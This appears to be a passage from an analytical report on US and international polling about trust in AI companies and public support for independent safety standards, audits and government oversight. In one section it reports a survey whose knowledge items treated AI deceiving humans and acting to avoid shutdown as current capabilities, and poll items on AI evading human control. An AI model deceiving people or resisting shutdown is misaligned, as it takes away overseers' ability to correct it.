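The 8-point drop from the 2023 figure to Quinnipiac's 74% in 2026 may not show a fall in distrust, because the two polls asked about different things. The drop exceeds the threshold for two polls of this size, which is under 5 points, but that test only accounts for sampling error. The 2023 poll asked about executives regulating AI, which means setting limits on their own companies. A person can think an executive honest and competent and still not want him to do that, so the 2023 figure should be higher than a general measure of distrust taken on the same day. The 2023 poll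 also asked about technology executives rather than AI company leaders, and surveyed voters rather than all adults.

The poll shows that distrust of technology executives as their own regulators was already widespread three years before the incidents of summer 2026, so those incidents can't have created it. Axios also called the poll an example of slowly eroding trust in technology companies, but a single poll can't show a decline.

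The institute's newer work doesn't supply the missing comparison. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Voters were choosing between two rule-makers, so the 24% may include people who distrust companies but distrust the government more.

### Whether the distrust is specific to AI

Low trust in AI company leaders could be specific to AI, or it could reflect how Americans feel about anyone powerful. Every June, Gallup asks people how much confidence they have in a list of institutions. In *June Wave 1* (2026), which had 1,001 respondents and a margin of error of 4 points, 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 17% for big business and 9% for Congress.

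Gallup's ratings are good for comparing institutions with one another but poor for comparison with other pollsters' results, such as Quinnipiac's 24%. Gallup offers the answers "a great deal", "quite a lot", "some" and "very little", and counts only the first two in its headline figure, while Quinnipiac's 24% is nearly all "some". If Gallup also counted "some", technology companies would rise from 20% to 58%, big business to 51% and Congress to 43%.

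The public trusts technology companies no less than other large companies. Pew's experiment found a gap of only 5 points between technology leaders and business leaders, so neither Pew's results nor Gallup's show that people view the technology industry very differently from business in general. Young adults take a harsh view of both. In Gallup's poll, 56% of adults aged 18 to 34 had very little confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27% of those 55 and over. For big business, the figures were 62% and 37%.

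The Bentley-Gallup survey suggests the opposite. Gallup reported that in 2026, 41% of adults trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, but only 27% trusted them to use AI responsibly. The gap was about as large in 2025, when Bentley University reported 43% for trust in businesses to act in society's best interest and 31% for trust in their use of AI. The two questions differ in more than the mention of AI, so AI may not account for the whole 14-point gap in 2026.

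These results can all be right. Americans seem to rate technology companies much as they rate other big companies, and to trust businesses of every kind less when the subject is AI. If so, part of the distrust is specific to AI, and little of it is specific to the technology industry. These results still don't measure trust in AI company leaders, because "large technology companies" will make many people think of Apple or Amazon, which are far more popular than OpenAI. A cleaner test would be to ask a random half of a sample about the leaders of AI companies and the other half about the leaders of, say, drug companies, in otherwise identical words.

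In an August 2026 social media post quoted by Common Dreams (2026), Dario Amodei described the public's negative view of AI as "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He argued that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry and always suspect a new scheme to cheat them. He said the causes "go back decades" and AI is "just the latest iteration". He doubted that any public relations campaign would help but thought that actually curing cancer might. An AI executive has an obvious interest in putting most of the blame on the past, but Gallup's long record allows a partial check of his claim. The table gives the percentage of respondents with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence.

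| | 1998 | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small business | 57% | 75% | 68% | 67% |
| Big business | 30% | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| Large technology companies | not asked | 32% | 26% | 20% |
| Congress | 28% | 13% | 7% | 9% |

On big business and Congress, Amodei is right. Confidence in big business had sunk to 16% by 2009, and confidence in Congress to 7% by 2014, eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Small business is an exception to his account. Two-thirds of Americans have a lot of confidence in it, so what they distrust is large companies, or perhaps distant ones. (This is little comfort to a frontier developer, which can hardly become small.)

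His account fits the technology industry less well. Gallup has asked about it only since 2020, when confidence in technology companies was 13 points higher than in big business. By 2026 the gap was 3 points. Half of the fall in confidence in technology companies came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and half came after, when confidence in big business did not fall. Something recently turned people against technology companies in particular. Gallup doesn't ask people for their reasons, so the cause could be AI, but it could also be social media or party politics, since 29% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats had confidence in these companies in 2026.

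Decades of distrust also don't easily explain sudden changes. They can explain why trust was low in 2026, but not why the share of people who felt unrepresented by those leading AI rose 10 points in 11 months, or why young adults' trust in businesses on AI fell by a third in a year. Old suspicions may well have made people quicker to think the worst of new events, but it still took new events to produce these changes.

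### Other countries

The largest recent collection of international surveys, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), doesn't show whether Americans are unusual in distrusting AI company leaders, because their questions are mostly about AI itself or about governments. HAI is Stanford University's institute for research on AI and society.

The closest international measure of trust in AI companies is a spring 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. About 48% agreed that companies that use AI will protect their personal data. As in the Bentley-Gallup survey, the question covered companies that use AI, not just those that develop it, and protecting data is a narrow task. Someone could trust a company with her address but not with a system that might help a stranger make a weapon. Stanford HAI reports only the average across countries, so the result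 doesn't show how Americans compare with people elsewhere.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and published the results in 2025. Stanford HAI uses their survey to compare employees' trust in AI at work. Overall, 53% of employees expressed trust. The figure was between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries, and far higher in India, China and Nigeria. The researchers asked whether people relied on AI's output when making decisions and were comfortable giving it the information it needed. The survey therefore measured trust in a tool, and a Nigerian employee who relies on a chatbot may have no opinion of the American executive whose company made it.

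Differences between countries also depend on who answered. This was an online survey, and in some poorer countries the respondents were younger, more urban and better educated than the population. Stanford HAI notes that the differences remain after controlling for age and education, but those controls can't show what people who are not online think. Ipsos also asks people whether they agree with a statement, and in some countries people agree more readily with any statement, which raises both their apparent trust and their apparent nervousness.

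Ipsos and Pew also asked about trust in governments to regulate AI, and got different results in the United States. In 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 44% told Pew that they trusted it to do so effectively. That 13-point gap is wider than many of the gaps between countries, so anyone comparing one country's Ipsos result with another's Pew result could mistake a difference between the surveys for a difference between the countries.

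These surveys do not show whether Americans distrust AI company leaders more or less than Germans or Indians do. Ipsos could find out cheaply by adding one question about AI company leaders to a survey it already runs in 30 countries every year.

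## Asking about support for independent standards and audits

In polls from 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who favour stricter oversight of AI ranges from 41% to 89%, probably mostly because the questions differ. Support is highest when people are asked to approve a single proposal with no stated drawback. It falls when the question includes arguments against the proposal, a rival option, or a "not sure" option. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent standards, which is near the top of the range, even though its question mentioned slower development.

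### Proposals that people can simply approve

Some of the highest figures come from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). On 18 and 19 June the firm asked 1,690 US adults whether they supported or opposed three rules. 89% wanted to require independent evaluators to review the most powerful AI systems before companies deploy them, and 89% wanted to make companies publish the results of their safety tests. 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. (Verasight gives this last figure as 80% in its summary, apparently because of rounding.)

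Respondents had only four answers to choose from, ranging from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". The question about independent review didn't mention cost, who would choose the evaluators, or what would happen to a system that failed. Someone who wants the review to be advisory and someone who wants systems to have to pass it before they can be used could both express support.

Questions about whether people support independent standards or audits invite acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is proposed. People may agree to be polite, to save effort, or because they assume a proposal in a survey must be sensible. Researchers usually detect acquiescence by putting the opposite proposal to a random half of the sample. Suppose 89% of one half supported mandatory review, and 25% of the other half supported letting companies release systems without it. These figures add up to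 114%, which would suggest that at least 14% of people would have accepted either proposal.

Verasight did not run this check on its safety questions, but a rough calculation shows how much acquiescence could matter. Let $a$ be the share of people who would say yes to anything and $t$ the share of everyone else who truly support the rule. The reported support is then

$$A = a + (1-a)t, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{A-a}{1-a}.$$

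If a fifth of respondents would say yes to anything, 86% of the others must still have supported independent review to produce the 89%. Only 41% of respondents in the same survey agreed that AI is having a positive impact on society, so no more than 41% can have agreed with everything. Even if 41% did, 81% of the others must have supported independent review. This limit may not hold for the review question, because people may have firm views on AI's impact and still say yes to a proposal about third-party evaluators that they have never thought about. But acquiescence alone is unlikely to have created the majority.

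The format does seem to produce high levels of support. Verasight asked half of the same respondents about a senator's proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, again without a "don't know" option, and 69% supported it. Among the other half, who were told that the senator was Bernie Sanders, 64% supported it, a difference that chance could explain. Giving up half a company is far more drastic than having its products tested. Americans may really want it, but an advocate who cites the 89% as proof of a consensus on audits should also be ready to accept the 69% as proof of a consensus on the stock transfer.

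Counting only strong support gives a stricter measure from the same data, since someone who is merely being agreeable will probably choose the milder answer. 53% of respondents strongly support independent review, 55% disclosure and 45% the power to block a release.

Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and an AI company disagree about safety, this time with "I'm not sure" as an option. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15% chose the company, and 35% weren't sure. Since 81% had supported letting the government block a risky system, at least 32% of adults supported that power but did not say the government should have the final say in a dispute. Most of them were probably unsure rather than on the company's side. Among people who picked a side, 77% picked the government, which is close to the 81% who supported the blocking power.

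The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed or disagreed with statements about AI. It found that 86% agreed there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Another 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Because that statement combines two claims but allows only one answer, a voter who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately, and will most likely agree.

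### Questions that state a cost or offer a list

In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report on a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works to keep the United States ahead in AI. Gallup presented two positions and stated the drawback of each. In response, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means reducing the rules. The other 11% were unsure.

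This is a fairer test than a bare proposal, though the wording still favours rules in two ways. "Maintain" suggests that rules already exist and someone wants to remove them, but there were few binding federal rules on AI safety in 2025. The question also combines AI safety with data security, so someone who only wants their bank details protected would choose the same answer as someone who fears a rogue AI system.

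The stated downside is also vague, as it was in Quinnipiac's question. Slower AI development does not sound like a downside to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. Neither pollster asked whether people would accept a year's delay to a medical tool their family might need, or a higher price for a product they use at work.

Gallup also found that 97% of adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. Of those surveyed, 54% wanted the US government to create the rules, 53% wanted companies to create a shared set together, and 16% thought each company should be allowed to create its own. These three figures add up to 123%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer. At least 13% of adults both agreed that there should be rules and thought each company should be allowed to create its own, so for them "rules" could mean self-regulation.

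Gallup let respondents choose more than one answer when it asked who should test AI systems before release. Independent experts were chosen by 72% of adults, the government by 48% and the company developing the system by 37%. At least 9% therefore chose both independent experts and the company, so the 72% doesn't measure how many would prefer independent experts to the company if they could choose only one.

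Choosing from a list takes more initiative than approving a proposal, which matters when comparing Gallup's 72% with Verasight's 89%. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) shows how low the figures can be when people choose from a list. In early June, the firm gave adults a list of AI policies and asked them to tick all those they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular, a tax-and-dividend idea, got 39.9%. Only 8.7% ticked the option of doing nothing, so leaving a box blank doesn't mean opposing the policy.

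Gallup and SCSP surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. The highlights in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) cover AI use, trust in the technology and job training, so the figures on rules and testing are best cited as 2025 opinion, from before the incidents of summer 2026. In the new survey, 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60%, which suggests that more people now feel able to answer questions about rules and testing.

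The September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll asked people which of two goals was more important for the United States. The Straits Times reported that 73% chose ensuring that AI is developed safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Hardly anyone declined to answer. But when Ipsos asked whether slowing down AI development would be good or bad, 55% said good, 13% said bad, and about a third weren't sure or didn't answer. At least 18% of adults therefore put safety first without saying that a slowdown would be good. Some of them may believe the country can have safety without slowing down, a view many AI executives used to express.

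Asking whether regulation is too weak or too strong gives both sides an equally respectable answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65% of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Stanford HAI asked about the future and reports a much closer result, with 41% saying federal AI regulation won't go far enough and 27% saying it will go too far. Most of the rest were unsure. The gap between 65% and 41% makes some sense, since people can think the government has done too little so far and still fear that it will overreach once it starts.

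### The same policy against different rivals

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on its June survey, reports support for federal oversight ranging from 59% to 78%, and attributes the range to differences in question framing. Given a choice between mandatory safety measures and no regulation of AI systems, 78% chose safety measures and only 8% chose no regulation. When a question gave arguments from supporters and critics of government testing for national security risks, 59% supported testing.

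These questions differ in both framing and the policies they describe. Someone could want mandatory safeguards and still not want government experts to have access to a company's unreleased model. The institute says it used split samples, giving different wordings to random groups. But its toplines show no reduced sample size for most of these questions, so the same voters probably answered them one after another. If so, a voter who had just chosen one kind of safety review may have chosen the next partly to be consistent.

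The institute also says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but it didn't do this for the option that got 78% support. It presented the mandatory option as a way to prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons and from evading human control, and mentioned no drawback. Support was lower when the institute included objections. A formal safety review before release got 65% support and 19% opposition after voters heard that it could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control. Shared international standards did worst, with 55% support and 26% opposition, after a warning that China would carry on without restrictions. The institute could have measured how much the China argument affected support by removing it for half the sample.

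The survey's clearest evidence on the effect of wording comes from two questions about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proves that such systems would be safe. The institute described the ban in almost the same words both times but changed the alternative.

| Choice offered | Temporary ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
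| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safeguards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

An advocate could accurately report that 63% of voters would ban more powerful AI, and an opponent could use the same survey to report that only 21% would. As the institute says, the 63% mostly reflects voters' dislike of having no regulation. To find out how many people want a ban, a pollster has to include the other policies a legislature might realistically pass.

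Among voters, 78% preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation, and 66% preferred them to a ban. If the same people answered both questions, between 44% and 66% preferred safeguards to both alternatives, which is solid support but well below 78%.

Opinion on local data centres followed the same pattern. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. This fell to 38% when the data centre came with rules on its AI systems, including safety requirements and job protections such as worker retraining. These rules would not reduce noise or electricity bills, so some voters may have been responding mainly to the promise of help for workers.

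The same goal can look popular or unpopular depending on what it is compared with. In the institute's survey, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage over developers' freedom to innovate. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 23% said staying ahead mattered more than safety. Together, the polls suggest that Americans rank national advantage above the freedom of AI companies but below safety.

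Among the organisations behind the polls in this section, only the AI Policy Institute argues for stricter regulation, although it calls its polling independent. It wrote and ran the questionnaire itself. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and reports that the results were close. This helps check its sample, but identical wording would reproduce any bias in the questions. SCSP's interest in American competitiveness would, if anything, lead it to favour faster AI development, so Gallup's 80% is unlikely to be the product of a campaign for regulation. Reuters is a news agency, and Verasight paid for its own survey.

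The institute's figures are mostly lower than Verasight's because it gave voters more alternatives and let them say they weren't sure. Its preferences are easier to see in the results it promotes. The subtitle of its report could have been about the 59%, and the cover summary features the 86% who support an off switch.

### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

A survey question that compares one policy with one alternative can't show which part of the policy people care about. Voters who choose government safety standards over company ones may care about safety, or about who is in charge. A conjoint experiment separates these reasons by having people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random.

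Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. One pair looked like this.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
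| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| The actors developing it would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

A respondent who chooses Proposal 1 might want safety, prefer the government to technology firms, or dislike international rules, and her choice alone doesn't show which. But the survey software mixed the features at random over 128,151 pairs. Among the proposals that aimed at safety, about half had rules developed by the government and the other half had rules developed by technology firms. National and international rules were split the same way. Averaged over so many pairs, the effects of the other features cancel out, so any remaining difference in support between safety and innovation proposals must come from the aim itself.

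The purpose of the regulation affected people's choices roughly four times as much as who wrote it. People chose 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of about 12 points. The gap between government authorities and technology firms was about 3 points, as was the gap between international and national rules.

The 12-point gap understates how often people chose safety when they had to decide. The two proposals in a pair were never identical, but they shared any given feature in about three pairs out of seven, and in those pairs that feature couldn't affect the choice. Let $d$ be the gap and $q$ the share of people who chose the safety proposal when its rival aimed at innovation. Then

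$$d = \frac{4}{7}(2q-1), \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{7d}{8}.$$

The unrounded gap of 12.5 points gives a $q$ of 61%. For Americans, $q$ was 65%, not far below the 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who put safety ahead of national leadership. But when one proposal came from government authorities and the other from technology firms, Americans chose the government proposal only about 52% of the time.

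Careless answers probably pulled all of these figures towards 50%. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and people chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. Each feature appeared equally often in both positions, so this habit doesn't favour any of them. When Lundgren and Tallberg left out the people who failed the check, the preferences were slightly stronger.

Respondents in the experiment also rated each proposal separately on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Going by the published estimates, the most popular combination, international safety rules from governments, averaged about 4.8. The least popular, national rules from technology firms to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5, still above the midpoint of 4. When people don't have to choose between proposals, they approve of nearly all of them, even one that lets the industry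 write rules to help itself. This is the best available reason to be careful with Verasight's 89%.

The preference for government over firms also varied more than the preference for safety. It was absent for AI in the workplace and clearest in policing, at nearly 5 points. It was 4 points larger in the second block of questions than in the first, and 3 points larger in the third than in the first. The overall average was about 3 points, which implies that people had almost no preference between government and technology firms when they began the survey. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order of the blocks.

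Countries differed a good deal. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with parentheses around gaps that are not statistically significant at the 5% level. A minus sign means people preferred the other option.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
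| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Chinese respondents showed nearly the reverse of the US pattern, caring a lot about who wrote the rules and hardly at all about whether the rules aimed at safety or innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on economic growth. Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to choose against government authority in a survey, which would enlarge the 10.5-point gap. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms as rule-makers, which Lundgren and Tallberg explain by saying that people look to private bodies where the state is less able to govern a complex technology.

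The Indian results are much less precise than the sample size of 2,060 suggests. Few people with little education answered, so the weighting counted some of them as up to 17 people each. The published weights imply a design effect of nearly 7, which makes the results about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 300. Without the weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both India and China. The table is therefore not good evidence that Indians don't care about AI safety.

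Within countries, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. Left-wing and right-wing respondents made similar choices. Respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety and an 8.6-point stronger preference for government over firms than respondents with none of these advantages. Lawmakers and executives mostly belong to the advantaged group, so they could easily misjudge what other people want from AI regulation.

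The survey provides only limited evidence about support for independent standards for frontier developers. It covered workplace software, police cameras and military drones, which raise different problems from a general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon. Respondents could also choose only between governments and technology firms. Gallup's respondents chose independent experts as testers far more often than they chose the government, so an independent body might well have been more popular than both options.

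### What stays the same when people have to choose

Support for stricter oversight looks steadier when people who weren't sure are left out. The last column of this table gives the share of the remaining Americans who chose the stricter option.

| Question | Stricter option | Other option | Stricter, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require independent review, no "not sure" (Verasight) | 89% | 11% | 89% |
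| Guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Keep safety rules or develop faster (Vigers and Lall) | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Required or voluntary government review (AI Policy Institute) | 65% | 22% | 75% |
| Government security testing, with arguments (AI Policy Institute) | 59% | 23% | 72% |
| Slowing AI good or bad (The Straits Times) | 55% | 13% | 81% |
| Government or companies have final say (Verasight) | 49% | 15% | 77% |
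| Regulation not far enough or too far (Stanford HAI) | 41% | 27% | 60% |

More people chose the stricter option every time, and in all but one case it got more than 70% of those who took a side. Much of the drop from 89% to 49% therefore comes from more people being unsure, and a smaller part from more people being opposed. Those who are unsure probably lean towards oversight too, because support was so high among Verasight's respondents, who couldn't answer "not sure". A legislator can reasonably conclude that most Americans with an opinion want firmer rules for AI companies, and that a large minority haven't thought about it enough for their support to be relied on once opponents start advertising.

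Preferences about who writes the rules are far less stable. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, so 72% of those who took a side chose the government. In the conjoint experiment, the figure for Americans was 52%. The institute asked only about who should set and check standards, and its company-led option said that companies would evaluate themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents were weighing two other features at the same time and were not told who would check compliance. So people may object more to companies evaluating themselves than to companies writing the rules. If that is right, public support is firmer for audits than for having independent bodies write the standards.

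None of these polls made people choose between an outside check and a company's own check at a stated price. A pollster could do so with a question like this:

> Some people think a company should have to pass a safety test run by an outside organisation before it releases a very advanced AI system, even if that delays the release by six months. Other people think the company should run its own safety tests and decide for itself when to release the system. Which is closer to your view, or don't you know enough to say?

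Half the sample should hear the company's side first. The length of the delay should also be randomly assigned, say one month, six months or two years. If support barely falls as the delay grows, people either want the outside test very much or don't mind waiting for AI. A second question, about a delay to a product they use themselves, would help distinguish between these explanations.

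## Finding out whom the public would trust to set and check standards

Someone who distrusts the company that built an AI system might trust a federal agency, a university laboratory or nobody to check it. Pollsters can't distinguish these views by asking only about AI executives, so they have to name the alternatives. The answers depend heavily on which alternatives are listed and what job they would do. In polls from 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who favoured AI companies for some part of the job ranged from 14% to 54%.

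### A choice among six kinds of organisation

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026). All three work at RAND, a research institute, and used its standing survey panel. They presented the results at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

They first asked how important it was for "a responsible entity" to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Out of 10, 48% of respondents rated this a 10 and 78% gave it at least a 6. Next came the question "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could choose one answer from a list in random order:

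- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common answer, followed by the two partnerships. More than half of the people who chose a form of governance picked one of the partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support, so a foreign government and no oversight evidently had the least.

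Sargent and his co-authors treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is probably right for many people, but others had a different reason to choose it. The first question gave "the U.S. government or a non-profit organization" as examples of a responsible entity, but the list of options included no nonprofit. Anyone who wanted a nonprofit or university scientists in charge had to choose "none of the above", as did anyone who distrusted every organisation on the list.

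The wording also limits what the study shows about standards. To "manage and operate" an AI system is to run it, so the question measures who people want in control of AI more than who they want checking it. A person who wants Google to run its own models and a federal agency to inspect them would have to answer "private firms", and would look like a supporter of self-regulation. The researchers chose this wording because they thought people would find it easier than an abstract question about governance, and they may be right.

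The researchers did not ask people for their reasons, and they left political party out of their analysis. They did estimate how people's other views and traits relate to their choices, using a multinomial logit model. This gives each option a score $x_j$ for a particular person, with "none of the above" fixed at zero, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{x_k}}.$$

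Each extra point of importance that someone gives to monitoring adds 0.208 to the score for a multinational partnership and 0.111 to the score for the US government, and takes 0.097 off the score for private firms. To see what this means in practice, take a woman born between 1965 and 1979 with a household income of $50,000 to $99,999, who rates the importance of US leadership in AI and her concern about Chinese leadership both at 8. The published coefficients predict these answers:

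| | Rates monitoring 5 | Rates monitoring 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 29% | 19% |
| Multinational partnership | 22% | 43% |
| Public-private partnership | 24% | 18% |
| US government | 12% | 14% |
| Private firms | 13% | 5% |
| Foreign government or no oversight | 1% | under 1% |

These are predictions for one kind of person, not shares of the public, and they have considerable statistical uncertainty. But they suggest that when people care more about oversight, the support goes mostly to a multinational body and hardly at all to their own government.

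This is surprising in a sample that cared so much about national leadership. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a companion report, shows that 72% of the same respondents rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. One possible explanation is that the "multinational partnership" option didn't specify the partners. Some people may have pictured the United States and its allies, and would have answered differently if the list had mentioned China.

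Party probably matters here, although this study can't show it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 51% of registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans favoured independence. A multinational regulator could therefore come first in a survey like RAND's and still face opposition from most Republicans.

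### Government, experts and companies

CNBC and Generation Lab's August 2026 poll of adults under 35 included an option that was not on RAND's list. Financial Express reported that 40% of respondents wanted the federal government to set AI rules, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation.

The government's lead is too small to rely on. When two answers compete within one question, a person who switches from one to the other changes the gap by two people's worth, so the margin of error for the gap is wider than for either share. For shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ it is

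$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}.$$

With 1,088 respondents this comes to 5.2 points before any allowance for weighting, and the gap was 4.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The pollsters asked who should determine whether and how to develop two kinds of AI system, one as good as human experts and one far better. For both, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth.

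The companies came first, however, among the 15% of respondents who knew least about AI. The best-informed 24% put international scientific organisations first for both kinds of system and independent ones second. The way knowledge was scored makes it hard to judge whether people turn away from the companies as they learn more. Bryson Gillette based the score on people's beliefs about what AI can already do, and the correct answers included deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. People who have read warnings about AI will do well on those items, and they have also read reasons to be wary of the companies.

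Anthropic, an AI company, paid for the largest survey on this subject (Anthropic, 2026). In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Of these, 43% trusted independent experts, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local government, and 15% AI companies. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. The low score for AI companies hardly serves Anthropic's interests. The high score for independent experts is more convenient for the company, which has proposed mandatory independent testing, but with a sample this large and a gap this wide, the result would probably be similar under a different sponsor.

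In a June 2026 survey, Verasight asked people whether they trusted Anthropic or the US government more to judge the safety of a new model, which the two were publicly disputing at the time. The results were 30% for the government and 14% for Anthropic, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Among those who picked a side, about two-thirds picked the government.

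This is a weak guide to general attitudes because so many respondents had no opinion. The question also brought in party politics by naming Anthropic and a live dispute. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Republicans preferred the government's judgement by 38% to 9%, and that Democrats did too, but less strongly. When the firm asked who should have the final say in disputes between the government and AI companies in general, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government. A Democrat who dislikes the Trump administration can support the government's authority over AI companies but hesitate to back it in this dispute.

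Neither question offered an outside evaluator as an option, although 89% of the same respondents supported requiring one. Some of the 30% who chose the government may therefore have preferred neither party to the dispute.

The survey also asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for themselves. 43% thought the proposals mainly served the companies, 9% thought they mainly served the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% didn't know enough to say. People can doubt a company's motives and still support the rule it proposes. Anthropic has proposed independent testing, and nearly everyone in the survey supported independent review when the question didn't mention who had proposed it. Verasight could measure how much the source matters by telling a random half of the sample that AI companies wrote the proposal.

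### Wanting more regulation from a Congress people distrust

In co/efficient's May 2026 poll, 58% of registered voters favoured more federal regulation of AI and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly, according to Veleonis. These shares add up to 141%, so at least 41% of voters must have given both answers, which is about seven in ten of those who wanted more regulation.

Other surveys also find that more people want AI regulated than trust the government to do it. In Anthropic's survey, 20% of respondents trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, but 71% said it should be involved in developing and regulating AI. At least 51% therefore wanted it involved without saying they trusted it to make the decisions. A KPMG study of 17 countries, which Axios reported in 2023, had already found a similar gap in the United States and elsewhere. Across those countries, 71%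 of people thought AI regulation was necessary, but confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was only 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in the United Kingdom.

The two answers can be consistent. A voter who believes that AI companies have bought Congress with campaign donations will want stricter rules and expect Congress to write weak ones. Voters who distrust Congress to regulate "responsibly" could expect too little regulation, too much, or just incompetence, and the co/efficient result doesn't show which. At least three explanations could account for why so many people want rules from an institution they distrust, and two Fox News polls help to choose between them.

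People may distrust Congress but distrust AI companies more, in which case they would likely choose government over industry to regulate AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters who should regulate AI. The tech industry drew 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while about one in ten voters wanted no regulation. The industry came first only because support for government was split among three options, which together drew 61%, more than twice the industry's share.

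Women and younger voters leaned towards the tech industry in the Fox News poll. In the RAND survey, however, women were less likely than men to choose private firms, and adults born in 1995 or later were less likely to do so than any older generation. The different answer options could explain this contrast. RAND's respondents could choose a partnership or "none of the above", while someone in the Fox News poll who distrusted politicians and wanted regulation could only choose the industry. Some of the 28% who chose the industry may therefore have done so because they distrusted politicians.

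**Agencies judged apart from Congress.** People may think badly of Congress but well of the officials who would do the work, just as someone can despise politicians and trust aircraft inspectors. The Fox News polls are weak evidence for this because their questions differed. In December, voters had to choose one answer, and 24% chose Congress. In May, 51% said "the federal government" should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, but voters could give the same answer for several bodies, which raised the figures for all of them.

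| | Should regulate AI, one choice (December 2025) | Should have a great deal of responsibility (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tech industry | 28% | 54% |
| Federal government | 35% (Congress 24%, president 11%) | 51% |
| State governments | 26% | 39% |

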